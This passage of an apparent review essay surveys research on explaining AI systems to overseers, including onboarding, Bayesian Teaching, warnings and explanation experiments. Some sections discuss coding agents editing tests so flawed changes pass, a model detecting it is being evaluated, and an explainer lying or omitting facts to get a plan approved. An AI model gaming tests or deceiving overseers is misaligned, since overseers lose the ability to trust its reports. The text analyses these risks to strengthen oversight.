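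They also propose testing whether people can predict the model's behaviour afterwards. That measures fidelity, which isn't enough for oversight. How well people do the task itself is a better measure, which Kim and colleagues also recommend.

### Explaining a system that nobody fully understands

Correcting an overseer's beliefs requires someone whose own beliefs are more accurate. In the radon work, experts understood how the gas enters a house and how quickly it decays. A planning program has an explicit list of what each action requires and does. Jacovi and colleagues don't require a correct account, but someone still has to know that the program misidentified grass as whiskers before telling the user. A large language model has no list comparable to the planning program's.

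Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, but Lindsey writes that over the past year it has moved towards work likely to help with safety within 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change by Google DeepMind's team. An explanation written today can't depend on full understanding, though neither change proves that such understanding is impossible.

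Other researchers are more hopeful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread early evidence as showing that networks pack unrelated concepts together arbitrarily. He reports that ordinary design improvements made 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer of an image model easy to interpret, where researchers had once found almost none. He calls his view a working hypothesis. In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) find that the neurons of language models can be described concisely, and they test descriptions by how well they predict when a neuron will fire. This is progress, but an overseer needs to know when an agent is likely to weaken a test, and can't yet work that out from descriptions of individual neurons.

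What experts know about a language model can also go out of date with the next release. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. An explanation advising overseers to look for trouble in the written reasoning would have become less useful after either upgrade.

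#### Describing behaviour instead

Overseers can often oversee a system without knowing the mechanism behind its behaviour. For example, a reviewer can learn to open the test files without knowing why the agent edits them. Tested descriptions of behaviour can replace the missing parts of the expert model if they specify the system version and tasks tested.

Such descriptions can support a decision even when the numbers are rough. The payment company found that one in five changes with edited tests was bad, but its sample was so small that the true rate could plausibly be from 8% to 42%. Even at 8%, a reviewer who spends five minutes on each such change and recognises the bad ones will find about one an hour. That is far quicker than reading every change in full, so the company can recommend looking at the test files before it knows the exact rate.

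Reassuring descriptions need much more evidence. If an agent deletes no files in 100 test runs, it could still delete files in as many as about 3% of runs. Real tasks may also differ from the tests, or the system may behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 that found internal signs that the model was treating a situation as an evaluation when its output didn't mention this. A company should therefore keep checking a sample of real work after release, and withdraw any statement that no longer holds.

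### When the explainer misleads

Anyone who knows what an overseer believes is also in a good position to deceive them. Suppose instead that the north corridor is open, and the hospital robot takes the south corridor because of a software fault. It could announce that the north corridor is closed. The overseer's updated model would be the same as before, and the 7-minute route would again look best. The two cases differ only in whether the correction is true in the robot's model, which the overseer can't see.

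Sreedharan and colleagues discuss this in a section on lies. The program can use the same search without requiring every correction to be true. The search then has many more possibilities to consider, so they remark that telling the truth may take less computation. But this does little to prevent lying if the truth would get the plan rejected.

An explanation can also mislead without containing a false statement. The one-sentence explanation of the robot's route worked partly because the overseer wrongly thought the walkway took 10 minutes. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that such minimal explanations could be called lies by omission, since they may rely on a person's false beliefs to stay short. They report that in user studies, laypeople seemed open to a robot lying if this was guaranteed to help the team. An overseer has no such guarantee, and part of the overseer's job is to find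 out whether the system is helping.

The dishonest party could also be a person. A vendor could survey customers and use the results to correct only the beliefs that made them cautious. In the payment company's case, the vendor might tell reviewers that most test edits are legitimate but leave out what the bad ones look like. Risk communication has the same weakness, because the interviews show what would persuade people as well as what would inform them.

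#### Independent checks

Overseers need to be able to check important claims without relying on the explainer. They can confirm that a corridor is closed with a door sensor or a phone call, and they can confirm what an agent changed in the test files by comparing the files before and after its work. Explanations should therefore use claims that overseers can check where possible. "The agent edited two tests, shown here" is more useful than "the agent took care to preserve the tests", even if both are true.

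Checking each claim in an explanation won't reveal what the explanation left out. To find omissions, someone independent of the vendor needs access to the known failures and to the system itself, so they can look for unlisted failures. They should compare what they find with what overseers are told. If the system explains itself in conversation, they also need the transcripts and should test the system with users who hold different mistaken beliefs. This would show whether it corrects people's excessive doubts but not their excessive trust.

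Tools that read a model's internal activity offer another check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train one copy of a language model to turn the original's internal activity (long lists of numbers) into text, and a second copy to reconstruct the numbers from that text alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than descriptions that please the user, but it doesn't directly reward truthful text, so a description could be plausible and wrong. The researchers backed up their audit findings with independent methods, and an overseer's organisation would need to do the same.

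Kim and colleagues suggest questioning a model while researchers alter its internals, to see whether its account matches the effects of the changes. A deceptive model would then have to keep its account consistent with evidence the researchers could observe directly.

Someone other than the explainer should test overseers on a mix of correct outputs and planted errors, because an explanation designed to win agreement could make overseers accept more of both. The testers should keep the planted errors secret from the explainer, who could otherwise warn overseers only about those errors.

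## Experiments with explanations built to correct a measured error

Very few researchers have identified how people misunderstand an AI system, written an explanation to correct the mistake, and tested whether it worked. The projects that come closest identified the mistake by interviewing users of a fitness app, by simulating a learner in software, or by recording when people relied on an AI system that was wrong. The clearest success was a trial in which people learned when to rely on an AI that looked for traffic lights in blurred photos, but it is uncertain whether targeting people's mistakes produced that result.

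### A fitness coach

The project most like the full risk communication method involved a fitness app rather than safety-critical AI. *Bringing Transparency Design into Practice* (Eiband, Schneider and colleagues, 2018) describes six months of work with Freeletics, a Munich company whose app uses AI to write each user a new training plan every week. Some users thought human coaches wrote the plans and contacted customer service to ask the coaches for changes. Others, given short workouts, did two or three days' worth in one session. The short workouts were meant for recovery, so these users were rejecting correct outputs and risking overtraining and injury.

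The team began with an expert model. AI developers and other staff explained the system at a workshop, the researchers wrote down its main components, and the developers corrected the draft. The model listed five kinds of data that shape a plan: the user's profile, their feedback, their fitness level, the training cycle, and circumstances such as injuries or equipment. The two most influential components were the user's performance class and the training cycle. The app assigns each user to one of nine classes by comparing their workout times with those of similar athletes, and a higher class brings harder workouts. The cycle lasts twelve weeks, varies the intensity and includes breaks.

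For the user model, the researchers interviewed 14 active users, recruited in a city park popular for workouts, and had them do a drawing task. These users generally knew about the inputs that the app displayed, such as age and past workout times, but not how the app combined them. None knew that the app used six months of workout times to set a performance class. They didn't know about the twelve-week cycle either, and some thought the easy workouts meant the plan was poor, so they trained more.

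The team then had to choose a target model, meaning what users should understand after seeing the explanation. Eleven people sorted 19 cards, each with a brief or detailed statement about the system, by how interesting the statement was and how much it would help them understand a recommendation. Four detailed cards ranked highest, covering performance classes, workout times, training cycles, and the choice between strength and cardio.

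Using risk communication, the team would have chosen the facts that change a decision. Both approaches would include the training cycle, since a user who knows about it has a reason to rest. The team could also add facts it thought important, but people's interests can be a poor guide to what they need. The code reviewers at the fictional payment company, for example, might well have been more curious about how a language model works than about edits to test files.

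Finally, the designers built two clickable prototypes, which gave a short explanation first and more detail on request. Seven users tried one and nine tried the other. The researchers compared the users' answers to comprehension questions with model answers written in advance. Of the 16 users, 15 had a correct or mostly correct understanding of training cycles, 14 of performance classes, and all 16 of workout times. However, several users overlooked the buttons for more detail.

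This is encouraging evidence that a company can carry out such a process on a real product, but much weaker evidence that the process produces better explanations than a good designer would have written without it. There was no control group, and people answered the questions just after exploring screens that contained the answers. Eiband and colleagues did not assess trust or find out whether anyone stopped squeezing three days of training into one. *From Use to Oversight* (2026) describes another study, in which learning how a music recommender worked gave people more accurate mental models and made them more satisfied with its output, though being satisfied with a system doesn't necessarily make someone good at overseeing it.

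### Bayesian Teaching

People often assume that an AI system will do what they would do. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, call this belief projection. Someone who can easily tell a barn from a flagpole will expect an image classifier to do so too, though the classifier may rely on different features.

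In their experiment, participants looked at a photo and two labels and guessed which label a "robot" would choose. The robot was ResNet-50, an image-recognition network. The instructions warned that it sometimes made mistakes, but participants never learned whether their guesses were right. In one case, the network had labelled a photo of a barn "flagpole". A participant who projected their own judgement onto the robot would have guessed "barn".

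#### Choosing examples with a simulated learner

One kind of explanation consisted of four images from the network's training data, two for each label. Bayesian Teaching chooses them by simulating a learner:

P(examples | y*, d*) ∝ f(y* | d*, examples)

Here d* is the photo and y* is the label that the AI gave it. On the right, f is the probability that the simulated learner will give the photo the same label after seeing the examples. The formula makes a set of examples more likely to be chosen the better it leads the learner to the AI's answer, even if that answer is wrong. With two possible labels,

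f = fit to examples of y* ÷ (fit to examples of y* + fit to examples of the other label)

where "fit" is how probable the photo would be as another member of the same category. Suppose the barn has a tall weathervane. With one set of examples, the photo's fit might be 0.06 for flagpoles and 0.04 for barns, so f is 0.6. With a second set, which shows flagpoles on roofs, the fits might be 0.09 and 0.01, so f is 0.9. The program is then one and a half times as likely to choose the second set. In the experiment, one group saw only sets that scored above 0.8, which Yang and colleagues call helpful. Another saw sets with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1.

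The simulated learner was a modified ResNet-50, which the researchers chose because that type of network is good at reproducing human labels. It initially treats both labels as equally likely. The method therefore models how people learn from examples, but not their belief that the AI will answer as a person would, which is the mistake it is supposed to correct.

Some participants also saw saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most affected the classifier's answer. The 15 conditions combined labels that were either informative or generic ("Category A") with helpful, random or no examples, and with one of two styles of map or none. The 631 participants each judged 150 photos, of which the AI had labelled 50 correctly and 100 wrongly.

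The main comparison was between 76 people who saw no explanation and 66 who saw both helpful examples and maps.

| Share of the AI's answers that people predicted | No explanation | Examples and maps |
|---|---|---|
| All photos (fidelity) | 49.8% | 55.0% |
| Photos the AI got wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| Photos the AI got right | 85.3% | 78.9% |

Random guessing would score about 50% in every row. Someone who always recognised the photo and assumed that the AI had too would score 0% on the AI's mistakes, 100% on its correct answers and 33% overall. People without an explanation were closer to this pattern than to random guessing. They fitted it more closely on familiar categories, where they were better at predicting correct answers and worse at predicting mistakes. The explanation moved people away from belief projection, but their overall accuracy was still only slightly better than chance.

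#### The maps found the errors

The saliency maps produced the improvement in predicting the AI's mistakes. Across all conditions, people who saw maps were better at predicting mistakes and somewhat worse at predicting correct answers. Helpful examples led to better predictions than random ones when the AI was right, but made no clear difference when it was wrong.

This matters because only the examples depended on a simulated learner. Yang and colleagues derive the maps from the same theory, but their procedure is mathematically equivalent to an existing way of making saliency maps, and it uses the classifier itself in place of a model of a person. The experiment therefore does little to support the idea that modelling the reader helps people anticipate errors. It better supports the simpler idea that people who can see which parts of an image the AI relied on stop assuming that it relies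 on the same parts they do.

The same saliency map may still mean different things to different people. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) proposes that people interpret a saliency map by comparing it with the one they would have drawn. A preregistered experiment on image classification supported the theory. If the theory also holds for radiologists, one who would have looked at the highlighted region may take the map as agreement, and one who would have looked elsewhere may take it as a warning.

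#### What happens when errors are rarer

The AI in this test was wrong twice as often as it was right. Most systems that people oversee are right far more often, and an explanation that makes people expect more errors will then do more damage. Yang and colleagues did not work out how much. The calculation below is not theirs, and it assumes that people would predict correct answers and mistakes at the same rates as in the experiment. If e is the share of the AI's answers that are wrong, then

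fidelity = (1 − e) × share of correct answers predicted + e × share of mistakes predicted

For an AI that is wrong 10% of the time, fidelity would be about 80% without the explanation (0.9 × 85.3 + 0.1 × 32.5) and about 75% with it (0.9 × 78.9 + 0.1 × 44.0). The explanation would therefore lower fidelity by about 5 points, even though it raised fidelity by 5 points in the experiment.

The explanation raises fidelity by 11.5 points on mistakes and lowers it by 6.4 points on correct answers. The gain and loss balance when 11.5e = 6.4(1 − e), where e is the error rate, which gives an e of about 36%. Below that rate, fidelity is higher without the explanation.

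But fidelity counts both kinds of wrong guess equally, and an overseer may consider one worse than the other. Out of 1,000 answers from an AI with a 10% error rate, the explanation would lead people to anticipate about 12 more of the 100 mistakes and to doubt about 58 more of the 900 correct answers. The explanation is worthwhile if a missed error does more than five times as much harm as a false alarm.

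| Share of the AI's answers that are wrong | Fidelity without explanation | Fidelity with explanation | How many false alarms a missed error must outweigh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% (the experiment) | 50% | 55% | 0.3 |
| 36% | 66% | 66% | 1 |
| 10% | 80% | 75% | 5 |
| 1% | 85% | 79% | 55 |

A missed brain haemorrhage is probably worse than five needless second readings, so a hospital might accept this trade-off at an error rate of 10%. At 1%, there would be up to 55 needless readings for each extra haemorrhage found, and the radiologists may not have time for them. Someone sorting holiday photos would have no reason to accept the trade-off at either rate.

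Even a hospital that wanted more suspicion could probably get most of the effect by simpler means. If a prediction that the AI will be wrong counts as a flag, discrimination (d′) was about 0.60 without the explanation and 0.65 with it, while the criterion for flagging fell from 0.75 to 0.48. With d′ unchanged, people suspicious enough to raise as many false alarms as they did with the explanation would have anticipated about 42% of the AI's mistakes, compared with the 44% observed. These rough figures come from group averages, but they suggest that the explanation mostly made people more suspicious.

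The task also differed from most oversight because participants had to predict the AI's answer without ever seeing it. Anyone shown a photo of a barn labelled "flagpole" could reject the label without help. Predicting answers in advance is more useful to someone deciding which cases to give the AI.

### Onboarding

Two studies led by Hussein Mozannar at MIT examine how people decide which cases to hand over to an AI system. Both aim to teach people, before they start work, where the system is more reliable than they are and where it is less so. The researchers call this onboarding.

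#### Teaching by example

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, treat a person's mental model of an AI as a rule for when to use its answer. Everyone starts with a rule, perhaps to use the AI whenever they feel unsure. A teaching example changes the rule for similar cases and leaves it the same for all others.

A program chooses the lesson's examples one at a time. At each step, it picks the example that would most reduce the combined errors of the person and the AI if the person applied what it teaches to similar cases. As with corrections in risk communication, an example has no value where the person already makes the right choice. If people don't apply what an example teaches to cases where it fails, this procedure achieves at least 63% of the error reduction that the best set of examples would.

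The researchers first tried the method on simulated learners who behaved as the theory assumes. In one simulation, the learners were better than the AI at the task but relied on it too much. Their accuracy was about 17 percentage points below the best achievable without teaching, and about 6 points below after 30 examples. Withholding the learners' original rule from the program raised the shortfall only slightly, to about 7 points, but withholding which questions the learners were good at raised it to about 13 points.

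Knowing what the learner believed barely improved the teaching, which counts against the view that an explanation should begin with its readers' beliefs. But this may not hold for a one-page explanation, which can't cover as much of a subject as 30 examples can, including parts the learner already understands. Real people may also keep using an old rule that a simulated learner drops at once. In another simulation, which used small photos of animals and vehicles, four examples raised accuracy from 91.0% to 96.3%.

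Real people learned less in an experiment by Mozannar and colleagues, in which 150 online workers answered questions about Wikipedia passages. For each question, workers could write their own answer or press a button to use the AI's. The AI, also simulated, was always right on some topics and always wrong on others.

One group of 50 workers studied nine teaching examples and wrote down a lesson from each. The program chose the examples without information about the workers' beliefs or ability, so the experiment did not test whether teaching can correct a measured mistake. Another 50 workers received no teaching but, unlike the taught group, could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

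The two groups scored almost the same, 58.2 with teaching and 57.6 without, on a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how closely the words of an answer match the right one. Taught workers did better on the questions they answered themselves (67.6 against 57.6) and worse on those they left to the AI (50.7 against 57.8). They matched people who could see the AI's answers, which may count in favour of the teaching, but the design can't separate the effect of teaching from the effect of seeing those answers. The remaining 50 workers, who studied examples chosen by an older method called LIME, scored 52.9.

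Only 25 of the 50 workers in the main teaching group wrote accurate lessons. Others wrote lessons that were too broad, such as that the AI was good at questions about people, when it was good only at questions about musicians. The workers with accurate lessons scored 62.8 and the rest 53.5. This doesn't prove that the lessons caused the higher scores, because careful workers may be better at both parts of the study. Even workers who wrote accurate lessons often didn't follow them.

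#### Teaching by rule

Half the workers had drawn the wrong lesson from the examples, so in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) had software write the lessons. This time they also measured people's reliance on the AI beforehand. The main task was to say whether a blurred photo of a road contained a traffic light. A preliminary group of 25 people judged photos alone and then with an AI's help, and the researchers recorded when each person chose to use the AI's answer.

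A program then searched for groups of similar photos on which people were making the wrong choice. It scored each group by its gain:

gain = errors under people's existing choices − errors under the new rule

Suppose people mostly ignored the AI on 40 night-time photos and got 14 wrong, while the AI alone gets 6 of the 40 wrong. The rule "use the AI here" then has a gain of 8 fewer errors. If people already used the AI on all 40, the gain would be zero and the program would leave the rule out. A group of photos also has to be large enough to be worth a lesson.

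A language model described each group in words, and the program looked for photos that the description wrongly included or left out. One early description of highways at night did not say that the roads were empty, because the photo captions mentioned cars only when cars were present. After the program found a similar caption about a busy city street, the language model changed the description to specify an uncongested highway.

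During onboarding, people judged a photo from each group, learned whether they and the AI had been right, and then read the rule with its description, accuracy figures and further examples. At the end they repeated the lessons they got wrong.

About 50 people per condition then judged 20 photos each. Everyone, with or without onboarding, had first read a card giving the AI's accuracy overall and on several kinds of photo, so the control group had a fairly good general explanation.

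| Condition | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI, no onboarding | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| With onboarding | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| With onboarding and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| With recommendations only | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| With a simpler onboarding | 80.4% | Not tested |

On the traffic-light task, onboarding raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, a difference that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. It also cut the time people took per photo from about 8 seconds to 6. Without onboarding, people using the AI did no better than people alone or the AI alone. People who had onboarding chose the AI's answer in 25.5% of cases, compared with 16.5% for those who did not. Mozannar and colleagues did not report how often people accepted the AI's wrong answers or rejected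 its right ones.

The recommendations were the same rules, shown beside the photos they applied to. Neither condition with recommendations was clearly better than the control, although one might expect a reminder at the right moment to help more than a lesson beforehand.

#### Did the targeting help?

The simpler onboarding in the table is the best available check on whether targeting caused the improvement. It used groups of photos found by another program, DOMINO, which searches for an AI's errors without accounting for how people rely on the AI. It gave people practice and feedback but no written rules. Its advantage over the control was not significant, which the researchers take as a sign that familiarity with the task does not fully explain the full version's benefit.

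That conclusion is stronger than the data support. The direct comparison is between 82.6% and 80.4%, a difference of 2.2 points with a standard error of about 1.9, so chance could easily explain it. Given how much people's scores varied, a trial would need about 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. Even a clear difference would not show whether it came from measuring people's reliance or from putting the rules into words.

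#### Why the exam lessons failed

The exam questions came from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and the AI was GPT-3.5. Onboarding made no difference. Accuracy was about 5 points lower with recommendations alone, though this drop was not significant after statistical correction. Mozannar and colleagues suspect there was little left to teach, because the AI was so much better than the participants that using its answer was usually right, and because its written explanations sometimes indicated uncertainty.

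Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, looked for other causes. A lesson is possible only if the AI's errors follow a pattern, which they assess with two numbers:

coverage = errors in the group ÷ all the AI's errors

error ratio = errors in the group ÷ correct answers in the group

They considered a lesson justified when the error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning that at least one answer in three was wrong. GPT-3.5 exceeded this in every maths subject they examined and in two health subjects, so a lack of patterns does not explain why the lessons failed. However, the program from the earlier study was poor at finding these known patterns. Giving a language model the wrong answers and asking what they had in common came close in some cases.

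The cut-off would have excluded the payment company's most useful finding. Four of the 6 bad changes had edited tests, a coverage of 67%, but so did 16 fine changes, which made the error ratio only 0.25. Stringham and colleagues accept that lower ratios may be worth teaching when mistakes are serious. Neither coverage nor the error ratio depends on what people already believe, so overseers could already know about a pattern that scores highly on both.

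They also question whether accuracy was the right measure. A person may correctly decide not to trust GPT-3.5 on a maths problem and then solve it incorrectly on their own. In their own user study, teaching helped people anticipate the model's failures but did not make the person and the model more accurate together. The value of anticipating failures depends on what the overseer can do next. A radiologist who doubts the CT tool can ask a colleague, but someone with no other source of help gains little from knowing that the AI is probably wrong.

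Lessons like these may become harder to find as models improve. On a set of school maths problems, GPT-3.5 had five kinds of problem above the cut-off, which together accounted for 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o had only one, which accounted for 11.2%. A short list of rules for GPT-4o would therefore have left most of its mistakes unexplained.

### Newer trials

A brief search of arXiv preprints in late 2026 found no trial of the whole risk communication method, from expert model and interviews through to measured oversight decisions, with people overseeing AI. It also found no experiment that identified a specific misconception about an AI system, refuted it, and measured whether people then caught more errors without raising more false alarms. Either kind of study may exist in a journal or an industry report.

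In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) cite the mental models method as a reason to make warnings about health chatbots relevant to readers' decisions and to explain how the risks arise. But they took the content of the warnings from published lists of AI risks, without first finding out what readers believed. The 384 participants who read the warnings trusted chatbots less than the 116 who saw only a standard disclaimer, but felt no more confident about when to rely on them. The researchers asked readers on each card whether they had already known the information, whereas a targeted design would have asked that before choosing the cards.

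*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested three short videos that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The videos shared the same introduction, conclusion and account of how the models learn from data. In the first experiment, 470 people watched one of the videos or none, then rated how far language models possess 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or feeling tired. The companion video raised these ratings. The machine and tool videos did not lower them, but they did affect other attitudes, including how far people trusted the models' outputs.

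In a second experiment, with 604 people, those who had watched the machine video were less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves. This is more useful than a general loss of trust, because a contradiction is a real sign of error. Yet the video does not seem to have made people think that language models have less of a mind. It may have changed how much people trusted the models' outputs, or just reminded them to read carefully. A study that measured only beliefs about mental capacities would have missed the video's effect.

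People's general beliefs about AI can also change without changing their decisions. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment in which warning people in advance about AI as a source lowered their general trust in it but did not reduce the influence of specific false content on their reasoning.

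## Experiments with general explanations, warnings and disclosed limitations

When overseers get an explanation of an AI system, it is usually a general one, such as a disclaimer under the chat box, an argument attached to each answer, or an introduction to the tool. A company can write these without interviewing its reviewers, so one that does interview them should expect its explanation to work better than a general one.

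### Warnings that AI makes mistakes

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested a one-line general explanation on 186 medical students: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Each student diagnosed three written cases, each of which fitted two diagnoses. After the student chose one, feedback attributed to ChatGPT argued for the other. Students who saw the warning changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who didn't.

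The result is less definite than the paper's title, because the 95% confidence interval means the warning could have halved the odds of a change or more than doubled them. The students also gave ChatGPT's advice only about half the weight that people usually give an adviser, so there was little trust for the warning to reduce. Because both diagnoses were plausible, the trial couldn't test whether the warning helps people reject bad advice in particular.

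A longer warning can explain why AI makes mistakes. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,223 American adults. Most of them read a misleading article, written with ChatGPT, in favour of trickle-down economics, the view that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. Some first read a passage explaining that AI text can repeat human biases and invent facts. Preparing people for misinformation before they see it is called inoculation. The passage lowered trust in AI-generated content in both experiments, but it didn't significantly reduce agreement with the article's claims. ChatGPT's one-line disclaimer, tested in the first experiment, had no significant effect on trust or agreement.

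In the second experiment, some people instead read a 77-word correction after the article. It said that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading, and it gave the main criticisms of the theory. These readers agreed less with the article. Among people who read both the inoculation and the correction, the article had no detectable influence. Spearing and colleagues suggest that the inoculation made readers suspicious without telling them what was wrong with the argument, whereas the correction gave them something to replace it with.

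In the second experiment, the inoculation's effect narrowly missed statistical significance but didn't differ significantly from the correction's, so the contrast between the two is less clear than it sounds. No participants read an accurate AI article on the subject, so we can't tell whether the inoculation also made people doubt true claims. A correction like this is possible only after someone has checked the article, which is the overseer's job.

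AI errors can still mislead people who have had hours of general training. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Those who received ChatGPT suggestions with planted errors scored lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received error-free suggestions. The trial had no group of untrained physicians, so it can't show whether the course helped.

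Some general measures do make people more cautious. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), 400 people answered logic questions from a law school admissions test and estimated quantities in images. They could revise each answer after seeing a language model's advice. The advice came with a disclaimer, with its uncertain parts highlighted, or in a form that implied the answer without stating it. These measures reduced overreliance but generally didn't improve appropriate reliance. Like the redesigned security warnings, they seem to have made people warier overall without making them better at recognising bad advice.

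### Explanations and sources beside an answer

Chatbots usually give reasons for an answer whether or not anyone asks. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured how those reasons affect users. They gave 308 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional language model called Theta answered every question, and half its answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

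| What came with the answer | People agreed when Theta was right | People agreed when Theta was wrong | Discrimination (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 0.10 |

The last column, which isn't from the study, treats disagreeing with Theta as flagging an error. The negative values mean people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. This isn't surprising, because the researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right.

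Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. The increase was larger for right answers, but the difference was not statistically significant. Sources, by contrast, made people agree more when Theta was right and less when it was wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar effect with another kind of AI advice. Explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but people overrode incorrect advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%).

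Explanations also made people less curious. When Theta gave a wrong answer with nothing attached, people had a follow-up question 65% of the time, compared with 28% when it attached an explanation.

#### When more agreement means better decisions

Making people agree more can still improve their decisions if the AI is usually right. If a is the share of the AI's answers that are right, then

accuracy = a × agreement with right answers + (1 − a) × disagreement with wrong answers

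Theta was right half the time (a = 0.5), and people were right 48% of the time with an explanation and 53% with sources. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would be right 72% of the time with an explanation, 69% with sources and 74% with both. Adding an explanation to the sources would improve people's accuracy once the AI was right more than about 57% of the time. Kim and colleagues point out the same trade-off but don't quantify it.

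But anyone who accepted everything from that AI would be right 90% of the time. The explanation raises accuracy there by bringing people closer to not overseeing the AI at all. An organisation that measures only the accuracy of final decisions could mistake this for better oversight.

#### What people did with the sources

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had sources and didn't open them. Those who opened a source may have been more careful to begin with, and most of them still got the question wrong. The links in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, but a chatbot that invents its sources could do harm by looking well researched.

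Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but also gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes the share about half. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it didn't. This suggests that people read explanations and notice some flaws. However, the researchers didn't plant the contradictions, so those three questions may have differed from the other nine in other ways. There were also no right answers with contradictory explanations for comparison.

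Before the experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT. Many of them, especially those who knew little about language models, thought its explanations described how it had reached its answers. An explanation of the system could correct this mistake, but the experiment didn't test one.

### Five ways to present an answer that people can't check

The sources in that experiment helped partly because people could look up the answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied how explanations affect people who can't. They had 125 high-school graduates judge answers to maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but mostly not enough to solve the problem.

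The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, and the researchers chose them so that half were right. Each participant judged eight answers and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. One group of 25 saw only the answers. The others also saw the model's full reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments on both sides. A different model wrote the arguments afterwards.

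| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Share of accepted answers that were wrong | Discrimination (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 47% | 0.16 |
| Full reasoning | 75% | 54% | 42% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% | 44% | 0.39 |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 44% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 41% | 0.54 |

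Palod and colleagues call the fourth column false trust. They conclude that the model's reasoning and the one-sided argument persuade people without informing them, and that only the two-sided version helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't show so clear a difference. False trust was highest among people who saw no explanation. The summary, like the two-sided version, led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than they did with no explanation. And d′, which Palod and colleagues didn't calculate, was slightly higher for the full reasoning than for the two-sided arguments. The main difference between those two groups is that readers of the full reasoning accepted more answers, both right and wrong.

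The groups were also small. If each judgement is independent, d′ was only about one and a half standard errors higher with the full reasoning or the two-sided arguments than with the bare answer. The two-sided version is still a sensible candidate for a larger trial, because people who saw it accepted wrong answers least often.

Participants also rated whether the explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. The one-sided argument scored highest, at 83%, and the full reasoning lowest, at 57%, although the model that wrote the one-sided argument had played no part in reaching the answer. The one-sided argument was also the only explanation that made people accept more wrong answers, so a company that chose its explanations by asking users what they found helpful would have picked a harmful one.

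The effect may also depend on what the reader already knows. Participants who said they couldn't solve a problem judged correctly 57% of the time with the two-sided arguments, compared with 47% with the bare answer. Those who said they knew the answer at once did worse with the two-sided arguments (62%) than with the bare answer (80%). Few participants said that, so the reversal may be chance, but it is plausible because a well-written argument for the wrong side could make someone doubt a correct answer.

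### Telling people about limitations at the start

An introduction can describe a tool's weaknesses before anyone uses it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, with 418 British adults and an AI that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer, in photos of skin lesions. Each person saw 15 of its predictions, each with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction.

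All participants read a long introduction, one part of which differed between five groups. One group saw no examples. Three groups saw two confident predictions, two unconfident ones, or one of each. The last group saw one of each and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photo could change the prediction a lot, even though the lesion was the same.

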